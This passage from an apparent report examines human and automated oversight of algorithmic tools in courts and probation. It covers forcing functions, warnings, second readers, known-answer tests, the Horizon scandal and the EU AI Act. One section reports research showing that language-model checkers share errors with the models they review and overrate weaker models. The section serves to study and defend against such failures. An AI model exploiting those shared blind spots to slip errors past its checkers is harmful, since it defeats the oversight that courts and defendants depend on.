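Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

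One forcing design hid the AI's suggestion until the participant clicked a button. Another had participants answer before seeing the suggestion, similar to the design Agudo and colleagues used. The third made people wait 30 seconds. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing design |
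|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people without AI answered 49% of the same meal questions correctly, so the AI's mistakes still lowered accuracy considerably. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives a court little reason to prefer a delay over a button.

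The common description of these designs as effective but unpopular is roughly right, though the dislike was mild. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but were only slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), a difference that could be chance. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes one researcher's view that professionals in health care and law may tolerate more friction than consumers do. Judges might, but a caseworker with a queue of files has a strong incentive to click through.

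Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient.

Later results are mixed. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation to make them engage with the problem. In the laboratory, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced participants' reliance on incorrect suggestions, but neither task closely resembles a legal decision such as whether to grant bail.

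Cognitive forcing may backfire. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much interruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse.

### Explanations, confidence levels and flags

In the food experiment, participants who saw explained suggestions immediately were right only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, although an explanation should in theory help a reviewer spot faulty reasoning. Telling some of them how confident the AI was when it was unsure made no significant difference. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations did any harm.

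Some research suggests that explanations can make reviewers more likely to trust an AI system's errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining what it contains. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. According to *Who Does What?*, Steyvers and colleagues found that language models' explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of the answers.

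Explanations probably help most when they make an answer easy to check, since people defer to software more when checking is harder, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports. In a draft ruling, a link to the exact paragraph of a cited case would let a clerk compare the two in a minute. A fluent paragraph about why the case supports the argument would only give the clerk more text to take on trust. For a risk score, a list of the recorded facts could help a reviewer spot a conviction that belongs to someone else, but not a fact that was given the wrong weight in the score.

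A different approach is to have the software flag information instead of recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes a web experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental-health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same algorithm only flagged information, their decisions stayed unbiased.

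This fits the earlier suggestion that displaying "detain" is riskier than listing missed court dates. But participants were already unbiased, so advice could only increase their measured bias. A format that makes wrong flags easy to ignore may also make correct ones easy to ignore.

### Written warnings

Warnings are easy to add, and courts already use them. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed risk scores at sentencing only with written warnings about their limits. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested those warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the most directly legal study on this question. Its 878 participants, all Americans with jury experience, received machine predictions for fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

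The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and how confident they felt, but not whether they granted bail, possibly because a small change in an estimate rarely raises it enough for someone to refuse bail. People also didn't get better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people that the predictions were not very accurate.

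The study then tested stronger measures. Giving people feedback and paying them for correct answers had a small, only weakly significant effect. Adding strong graphical warnings made people clearly less likely to follow the advice, but this happened when the advice was closer to the truth.

That result gives reason to doubt that making officials more suspicious will fix automation bias. A general warning applies equally to every score, so a reviewer who takes it seriously still doesn't know which scores to doubt. The students in the NASA-funded experiment also knew that their aid could fail, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

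Judges who are sentencing defendants may respond to warnings differently from former jurors making bail decisions, because the judges may have seen hundreds of scores and already know the standard warnings. That familiarity could make the warnings more useful to them or easier to skip.

### Planted errors

Reviewers who seldom see an error get little practice at finding one, and people searching for rare targets miss a larger share of them. Airport security addresses this with software that adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners see more threats than they otherwise would, and their managers learn what share they detect.

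A court office could plant invented citations in drafts. Suppose it adds 40 to a batch of 1,000 drafts and the clerks find 28. Their detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. If the clerks found seven real false citations in the same batch, and they catch real and planted ones equally well, there were about ten real ones:

real errors ≈ 7 ÷ (28 ÷ 40) = 10

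About three errors are therefore still in the drafts. Software engineers have used this method, known as error seeding, to estimate how many bugs they have missed, an estimate that ordinary review cannot provide.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Invented cases are the easiest to plant, but a clerk who searched for every case name could find them all and still miss every real case cited for the wrong rule. Planting subtle errors takes a lawyer's time. Planting a risk score of 34% in place of 39% would be useless, because the officer would have nothing to check it against.

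Planting errors to test reviewers also carries a risk in courts that it does not in airports, because a draft with a planted error could be docketed by mistake. Chambers in Mississippi and New Jersey have docketed drafts that no one had reviewed. Testing reviewers on copies of closed cases would be safer, although reviewers who recognised the test might try harder than usual.

It is an open question whether regularly planting errors would keep legal reviewers alert. In the experiments with physicians and radiologists, researchers planted errors to measure how people respond to wrong advice, not to maintain their attention over months of work.

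### A second reader

If one reviewer misses 30% of errors, a second might catch most of what is left. How many errors both miss depends on how similar their blind spots are:

missed by both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are uncorrelated, 9% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, about 15% do. If they always miss the same errors, 30% get past both, the same as with one reviewer.

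The second reader should not see the first result, because a clerk who knows that a colleague approved the draft may read it to confirm that view. For risk assessments, the second reader should not see the score either, because the same number could anchor both readers. Hiding the first result and the score can remove one source of shared mistakes, but two clerks with the same training will still miss some of the same errors.

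According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes a RisCanvi rating needs final approval from another person. This second check can stop bad overrides, but it offers no protection when an official accepts a wrong rating. It also makes agreeing with the software easier than disagreeing.

Doctors have tried using software as a second reader, which is close to what Agudo and colleagues recommend. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases with AI assistance. The paper also cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers gained most, and contrasts it with the mammography experiment in which inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled. Inexperienced reviewers, who most need a second opinion, are probably also the least able to reject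 a bad one.

If a second person took 20 minutes to reread each file, checking all 43,500 OxRec assessments in a year would take 14,500 hours, the work of about nine full-time staff. A second reader would also raise more false alarms. If each reader wrongly questioned 5% of sound cases, and rarely the same ones, nearly 10% of sound cases would need another look.

### Automated checks and AI checkers

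Software can look up citations and search sources for quoted words, which is the simplest part of this work. It is fast and isn't affected by fatigue, but a lookup cannot establish whether a real case supports the rule it is cited for.

A language model can try to check the draft against the case, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share mistakes on general multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

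Models from the same company had more errors in common. But more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A court that buys its drafting tool and its checker from different vendors may therefore not get an independent check.

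When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake. A strong checker would therefore tend to overrate the work of a weaker drafting tool.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, using 15 models that anyone can download and five sets of claims. On average, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim about 13% of the time.

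The formula for two human readers also applies to two models. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors were unrelated, only 0.5% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for written answers, about 2.1% would. Using both models is still worthwhile because it removes more than half of the errors the better model would make alone. But about four times as many errors remain as a court would expect if it assumed the models' errors were independent.

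Choosing a checker from a different family of models helped surprisingly little. The researchers measured this by reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one method, pairs from different families shared errors on 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. Choosing a more accurate checker probably helps more than choosing one from a different family. Adding more checkers also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

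They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A clerk could ask both models whether a court required a warrant, and then separately whether it did not. If both models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. In the study, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. The method missed the rest because both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so their answers were as consistent as correct answers would have been.

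None of these tests used court documents. A checker with the full text of the cited case might do much better than a model answering from memory, since it would have information that the drafting model may have lacked. It could also do worse on a 60-page judgment than on a one-line claim.

### Errors caught, time spent and good advice rejected

The food experiment gives a rough idea of how much good advice people lose when a design forces them to think harder. Forcing helped a lot when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy was nearly the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they chose the right ingredient for about 67% of those meals with forcing and 72% without, though this difference could be due to chance.

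If the loss is real, forcing pays off only when the AI is wrong fairly often:

| In 1,000 cases | AI wrong in 25% | AI wrong in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra correct answers when the AI is wrong | About 48 | About 10 |
| Correct answers lost when the AI is right | About 38 | About 48 |

The safeguard breaks even when the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, though in court they are not. A judge might reasonably accept several small mistakes to spare someone a needless year in prison. Still, the calculation shows why a safeguard that works in an experiment with many planted errors could do harm when the AI is usually right.

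Automated checks involve a similar trade-off. Suppose 100 rulings contain 40 citations each, and 1% of the citations are false. A checker that catches 90% of the false citations and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones would produce 234 warnings, only 36 of them justified. At five minutes a warning, a clerk would spend almost 20 hours reviewing them, compared with more than 330 hours to check all 4,000 citations by hand at the same speed. But after seeing so many false warnings, the clerk may start ignoring them. Raji and Liu cite a hospital study in which even a small number of bad predictions about sepsis caused alert fatigue, where people stop responding to warnings.

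A compromise that needs fewer staff is to make the extra effort only where people and software disagree. Probation officers could record their own view before seeing the score, and someone else could examine the conflicts. If officers disagreed with the score in 22% of cases, as they did in their final judgements with OxRec, there would be about 9,600 files a year to examine. At 20 minutes each, this would take about two full-time staff instead of nine. The true number would probably be higher, because some officers may now agree with the score only because they have seen it. This check would also miss cases in which the officer and the score were wrong in the same way.

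## What checks find errors that no single reviewer can see?

If an officer and a risk score are wrong in the same way, there is no disagreement to give anyone a reason to reopen the file. Finding such an error usually requires checking the software itself or examining thousands of its results together. Engineers and statisticians routinely do this in other fields, and several of their methods cost far less than having a second person read the files.

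### Tests with known answers

The simplest check is to enter the details of an invented person whose correct score the testers know. If the tool has a published formula, they can work out the score by hand, enter the same facts into the software that officers use, and compare the two scores.

Suppose the Dutch probation service had done this before it launched OxRec in 2018. The testers invent four people and choose their answers so that each has a total of −0.5 under the published weights. The correct formula and the service's faulty software would have given these two-year risks of general reoffending:

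| Invented person | Published formula | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| Not detained, no drug problem | 32.4% | 40.9% |
| Detained for a year, no drug problem | 40.9% | 32.4% |
| Detained for three months, no drug problem | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Detained for three months, drug problem | 40.9% | 39.4% |

The first two results mirror each other, so a programmer would probably have suspected within minutes that the formulas were swapped. The third person's score is right only because two faults cancel out.

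The fourth person's score exposes the wrong drug weight only if the testers insist on an exact match, which they can do because the arithmetic has one right answer. If they accepted any score within two points because the score is only a rough guide, they would miss the fault.

The Inspectorate tried all 2.9 million combinations of answers to measure the damage, but finding the faults would have taken far fewer tests. OxRec adds up its weights separately, so testers could start with one invented person and change one answer at a time. A few dozen tests would cover every weight and both formulas. A programmer can automate them and rerun them whenever the code changes. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* recommends that the service verify its software before launch and after changes.

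Such a test compares software with its specification, so it can't reveal a fault in the specification. Robodebt would have passed, because the software averaged people's income as officials intended. OxRec's Swedish weights would also have passed, even if they suited Dutch suspects badly.

The method is harder to apply to a language model, which has no formula. A court could keep a set of closed cases in which lawyers have already checked every citation and holding, and run each new version of its drafting tool on them. This would show whether an upgrade made the tool worse on those cases. It would be less reliable as a guide to new cases, partly because a language model may answer the same question differently when asked again.

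### Recalculating and validating real scores

Tests that use invented people cover only the situations that the testers think of. In an independent recalculation, a second team writes its own program from the published description, without looking at the original code, and compares its results with scores that the agency has issued. Researchers did something similar in Allegheny County when they recalculated the child-welfare scores from corrected data.

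The errors a second team can find depend on where it gets its facts. If it goes back to the original records, it can find a failed database lookup that turned a long family history into a zero. If it reuses the answers stored with each score, it will repeat the mistake. Both teams might also make the same mistake in reading an unclear instruction, such as one about whether a night in a police cell counts as detention.

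Neither method shows whether the scores predict anything. To test that, researchers have to compare the scores with what people went on to do, and repeat the comparison as the population changes. They should use the scores that judges and officers saw, not ones they recalculate in their own software, as in the Dutch study of OxRec.

An agency can have correct code and still not know how accurate its scores are. The Dutch service's three tools for sexual offences had no coding faults in their individual scores, but only Static-99R had been validated in the Netherlands, on men held in prisons or care institutions between 1995 and 2002. It ranked them reasonably well (74%, where random guessing would get 50%), but nobody had examined its calibration, meaning whether the reoffending rates it predicted matched the actual rates.

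Another of the tools, Acute-2007, had no known Dutch validation, and officers used it only about 400 times a year. If a tool predicted a 10% risk for a group whose true rate was 12%, researchers would need roughly 1,850 cases to detect the gap reliably. Collecting that many at 400 a year would take more than four years, plus the wait for outcomes. A small agency may have to pool its data with other agencies to validate such a tool.

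### Blind audits and monitoring

An agency can also pick cases at random and have a second official decide them again from the same file, with the AI output removed. Unlike a review of disagreements, this includes cases where the first official and the software agreed.

Suppose the second official reaches a different risk category in 125 of 500 files, or 25%. The software may not have caused all of those differences, because two people often disagree about a hard case. The agency therefore needs a comparison, such as another 500 files that two officials assess without seeing any score. If they differ in 90 files, or 18%, the difference of seven percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the score changed decisions, with a margin of error of about five points. Someone would still have to examine the files to learn whether the changes improved the decisions.

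Blind audits are good at finding errors that are visible in the file. An auditor who reads a full trial record may find the witness's correction that an AI summary left out. An audit would not have found OxRec's wrong drug weight, because nothing in the file showed it. An audit might have given a hint of the swapped formulas if the blind officials had consistently rated people who had never been in detention lower than the software did.

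Monitoring takes less work because the agency already has the data. The Dutch service ran OxRec about 840 times a week. At that volume, if 20% of a tool's scores are normally "high", the weekly share will usually vary by chance between about 17% and 23%. A jump to 26% in the week after a software update would be a good reason to check the update. Changes in override rates can also be a warning. A sudden rise may mean that officers have noticed something odd, and a sudden fall may mean that they have stopped reading the file.

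Both signals reveal an error only when something changes. OxRec's faults were there from the first day, so the weekly figures could have looked steady for seven years. The override rate would not have revealed them either, because officers agreed with OxRec nearly as often as with the tools that had no coding faults.

Comparing the scores with the validation study would have worked better. In that study, 28% of the people who had not been in prison reoffended within two years, so a correct tool should have given similar people an average score of about 28%. The swapped formula turns a score of 28% into 35%. The service could have seen such a gap within weeks of the launch, without waiting for anyone to reoffend. It might have mistakenly attributed the gap to a change in the people it was assessing, but it would at least have had a reason to run a test.

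### Version logs and incident reports

A version log records every change to a program and the date of each change. It rarely reveals a fault by itself, but once someone finds a fault, the log shows how long it has been there and which cases it may have affected. A version log helped the Inspectorate date OxRec's faults to 2018. If a court uses a language model that a vendor runs on its own computers, the court would also have to record which version produced each draft, because the vendor may replace the model between rulings.

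A central register of incident reports brings together errors that people notice separately. A clerk who finds an invented case may correct it and move on, but the register could show that a dozen clerks have had the same problem with the same tool. A register can't include errors that nobody notices, and it is of little use to defendants if the organisation that keeps it doesn't let them see it.

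### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

British Post Office branches used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. When Horizon recorded a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible, and often prosecuted. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* puts the number of wrongful convictions at more than 700. Horizon was not AI, but its figures carried authority in court even though nobody there could check them, and the same could happen with an AI system's output.

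The sub-postmasters were well placed to notice the errors because they knew what they had sold and could count the cash in the till. But each saw only one branch, and many later recalled a helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors that suggested other branches had it too. Defendants had difficulty getting system logs, error reports and documentation, according to a submission by BCS, the British professional body for computing, quoted in Computer Weekly.

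English law made this worse because courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 1999, a party relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and the courts fell back on an older presumption about mechanical instruments. That presumption makes some sense for a clock or a traffic light, which usually fails visibly, but software can handle a million transactions correctly and get the next one wrong.

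Mason (2025) acknowledges in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that a defendant can rebut the presumption. But in practice, the sub-postmasters needed evidence of a fault to challenge Horizon, and most of that evidence was in Post Office and Fujitsu records. They got much of it only through a group lawsuit. In that case, the High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

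The British government has blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. This explanation has merit, since disclosing the error records would have given defendants the evidence they needed under the existing law. But the presumption that the computer was working correctly made it easier for prosecutors to disclose nothing, because they could still rely on the computer's output.

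### Where reform stands

Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on changing the law, including whether to treat records such as text messages differently from figures that software generates.

In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed replacing the presumption. Her amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew the amendment after the minister responsible offered to keep working on the problem through court rules and guidance for prosecutors. Lord Keen, for the Conservative opposition, complained that the call for evidence was by then almost a year old (Parallel Parliament).

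Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, read out a comparison that the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that criminal justice in those countries had not stopped working. That is fairly good evidence that such requirements wouldn't paralyse the courts, though it doesn't show that courts in those countries catch more software errors.

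The rules now being drafted are much narrower than the amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. They approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the members of the Lords who had taken part in the debate. According to the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026), the drafts would encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence.

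One of those conditions, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that the information a person supplied to a machine was accurate. The same section expressly preserves a presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Stricter compliance with the condition could help a defendant whose record contains a typing error, but it would do little for a sub-postmaster who entered every sale correctly when the program produced a false shortfall.

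The next set of amendments, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not include even these draft rules. The amendments mostly took effect on 5 October and made no change to Part 20, where the draft rules belong. Neither the bill nor these amendments removed the presumption.

The legal reform charity JUSTICE supports conditions on computer evidence partly because of AI (JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026)). AI also makes it harder to say what the presumption that a computer was operating correctly means. A language model that invents a case may be "operating correctly" in the sense that its code ran as intended, so a court that presumes correct operation should not infer that the output is true.

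### DNA software and access to code

To challenge a program, a defendant needs to know that someone used it and what facts went into it. OxRec's formula was public and its scores appeared in probation reports, so a lawyer with the thirteen answers could have recalculated a client's score. But lawyers had no motive to correct a client's score that was too low, and to catch one that was too high, they would have had to suspect an arithmetic error in an official document.

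With more complex software, the defence may also need the code and money for an expert who can read it. American courts have considered this mainly in DNA cases. When a sample contains DNA from several people, laboratories use software to estimate a likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. A ratio of 10,000 supports the prosecution, and a ratio below 1 supports the defence.

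Developers test DNA-analysis software on mixtures made in a laboratory from known people's DNA. These tests are valuable but can miss a fault that appears only in an unusual mixture. In 2015, the authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding fault in STRmix, a widely used program, had affected likelihood ratios in 60 criminal cases. The developers described the fault as minor. That could well be right if a ratio of ten billion became nine billion, but the same proportional error would matter more to a jury if the ratio were close to 1.

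In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case, New Jersey's intermediate appeal court gave the defence access to the code of TrueAllele, a DNA program whose results the prosecution wanted to use. The program's maker, Cybergenetics, treated the code as a trade secret. It argued that validation studies were enough to show that the program was reliable, and it offered to let the defence inspect the code only on terms that the defence considered too restrictive. The court ordered access under a protective order, which lets an expert examine the code but not reveal it. It noted that outside reviewers had found problems in similar programs that had already been validated.

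New York City's medical examiner developed one of those programs, the Forensic Statistical Tool. After a federal judge gave the defence access in 2016, an expert named Nathaniel Adams found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculation without a warning to the user. The laboratory maintained that its method was still sound.

Before New Jersey's highest court decided *State v. Chun* (2008), two outside firms examined the code of the Alcotest, a breath-testing device. They found an error that could produce a wrong result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court accepted the device as generally reliable but required a correction. One review thus addressed the problem for drivers across the state, most of whom could not have paid for an expert.

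Together with the Dutch inspection and the recalculation in Allegheny County, these cases are good evidence that outside checks can find errors in justice software. They can't show how common such errors are, because people tend to examine code when they already have a dispute, and a review that finds nothing attracts little attention. None of these cases established how many verdicts or sentences the errors changed.

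### Secrecy, cost and audits on paper

Developers object that disclosing code would let competitors copy it. Protective orders are a reasonable answer in most cases, since courts already use them for other commercial secrets. An agency can also avoid part of the dispute by writing a right of inspection into the purchase contract. Tests with known answers require only running the program, so even a company that keeps its code secret has little reason to refuse them.

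Cost is a stronger objection. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and its developer estimated that an expert reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all. A useful review would concentrate on the parts that calculate the result and the situations where tests give strange answers, but even that would be too expensive to repeat for every defendant. There is a better argument for one public review of each major version, with the results available to every court that uses it.

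English reformers have tried to limit the burden on courts by matching the scrutiny to the type of software. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in law enforcement, proposed three tiers, with the strictest scrutiny for complex AI systems that produce probabilities and the lightest for regulated systems that follow fixed rules. Courts would then not need to hold a hearing about every text message. But Horizon was an accounting system, and Robodebt's fault was in a simple division, so a court that sorted software by complexity might have given both the lightest check. It would probably be better to base the level of scrutiny on how much harm an error could do and whether the defendant has any other way to expose it.

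An audit can also consist entirely of reading documents. The Dutch probation service had carried out a privacy assessment of its whole advisory process, as European data protection law requires for risky uses of personal data. The Inspectorate found that the assessment did not mention the algorithms. Even a thorough assessment would have missed the faults, because it would have described the formula the service intended to use, which differed from the faulty one in use.

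Public registers of algorithms have the same weakness. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security reports that its high-risk AI systems and other important algorithms have been in the national register since the end of 2025. Outsiders can learn from the register that a tool exists, but not whether its software is correct.

The service plans to check the software before bringing OxRec back, and it has promised an evaluation protocol and a written justification for each of its risk tools. The Inspectorate also wants a progress report every six months. The software check is the most useful of these measures, provided that the checkers run invented people's details through the live software and publish its answers next to the correct ones. Any defence lawyer could then repeat the test.

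## What does the law require of human oversight?

The Dutch probation service has promised software checks that would test the tool itself, but laws on AI in the justice system tend to rely more on the person using it. The European Union adopted the most detailed of these laws, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act sets stricter duties for riskier systems and, unusually, mentions automation bias by name.

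### Article 14

Article 14 sets out the duty of human oversight for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both. For a risk score, the provider might build a screen that asks for the officer's opinion before showing the score, or specify that a colleague must review disagreements, though Article 14 requires neither.

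It does list what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". OxRec shows how much each ability would have helped:

| What the overseer must be able to do | The position of an officer using OxRec |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | The software hid the weights, and the wrong scores looked normal |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training compared the officer's own judgement to a coin toss |
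| Interpret the output correctly | The officer saw a percentage and a label, but not what had raised or lowered them |
| Decide not to use the system, or override it | Running OxRec was compulsory, but officers departed from its result in 22% of cases |
| Stop the system safely | Only the service's management could pause it for everyone |

Better training and a clearer screen would have improved most of these rows. But even an officer with all five abilities would have had no way to discover that the formulas were swapped. Other duties for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, robustness and technical documentation, would have been more likely to expose the fault because they concern the software rather than the person reading its output.

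On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that a provider enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system. It doesn't set a share of errors that they must catch. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen, but the warnings that Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested did not change people's bail decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

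Article 14 requires a second person to check a system's output only when the system identifies people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face on a camera to a database. It does not require a second reader for a reoffending score or a draft judgment. Where the rule applies, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver therefore covers some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

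### Which justice uses are high-risk?

The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex. They include criminal justice tools that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending or evaluate the reliability of evidence, and systems that decide whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits. In the courts, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The Act's preamble justifies this by the risk of "biases, errors and opacity", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*.

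The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of how it would draw the line:

| Use in court | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Searching published rulings and summarising them | Exempt |
| Improving the style of a judge's draft | Exempt |
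| Checking a finished draft for factual questions it missed | Exempt |
| Transcribing a hearing | Not covered |
| Building a timeline from the evidence without evaluating it | Not covered |

These lines depend on how close a tool is to the decision, which is a reasonable way to limit the burden on courts but less suitable for catching small errors. A transcript that drops the word "not" can reverse a witness's evidence, and a summary of a published ruling can leave out an exception that decides the case. The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect someone's fundamental rights, but treats transcription as a purely technical task unless another AI system then summarises the transcript and picks out the key arguments.

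A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by putting a person in charge of it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The type of human involvement can help show that a system does only narrow or preparatory work and so is not high-risk, but a system that profiles people can't be exempted this way. The guidelines also treat linked tools as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a judgment-drafting tool into parts that each look harmless.

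Rules based on a system's intended purpose do not fully cover general chatbots. The law clerk in Mississippi used Perplexity and the intern in New Jersey used ChatGPT, and neither product was made specifically for judges. An organisation that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on a provider's duties, but those duties are hard to enforce when an intern uses a chatbot against chambers' rules.

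### When do the duties begin?

The high-risk rules for justice were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the burden of compliance partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to apply the rules.

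The rules for the uses in the annex, including those in justice, now apply from 2 December 2027 under the amended *Article 113*. Under *Article 111*, they generally apply to a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly after that date. But if the existing system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

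The original Act already included the 2030 deadline, but the amendment lets more systems qualify for it. A public authority's tool used to count as existing only if it was in use before August 2026, and the amendment moved that cutoff to December 2027. A court that introduces a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before it has to meet the oversight rules, provided the design doesn't change significantly. A court that introduces the same tool a month later would have to comply from the start.

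OxRec falls under the same deadline. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* had already given August 2030 as the start date for most of the service's duties, twelve years after officers began using the tool. However, the duty to ensure that staff knew enough about AI to use it responsibly was in force when the Inspectorate investigated. The amendment has since weakened this duty, and organisations now only have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI.

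### Is OxRec an AI system?

All of this assumes that OxRec is AI in the legal sense, which the probation service denied, arguing that the tool does not keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate replied that the Act's definition covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment, so a system that never adapts can still qualify. The Inspectorate concluded in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that OxRec is a high-risk AI system. Because the service had decided otherwise, it had taken no steps to prepare for the Act.

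Bijlsma and three other Dutch scholars agree with the Inspectorate that a system doesn't have to learn continuously to meet the Act's definition. They consider inference the harder part of the definition. Inference is the ability to work out from input how to produce an output such as a prediction. Taken literally, this would cover a pocket calculator, so the preamble to the Act requires more than basic data processing.

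The Inspectorate argues that OxRec involves inference because a computer derived its weights from the records of Swedish prisoners whose later offences were known, which is how supervised machine learning works. The scholars find this persuasive at first sight but consider two objections.

One objection is that the Commission's guidelines exclude simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The scholars reject it because no such rule of thumb could reproduce OxRec's combination of risk factors.

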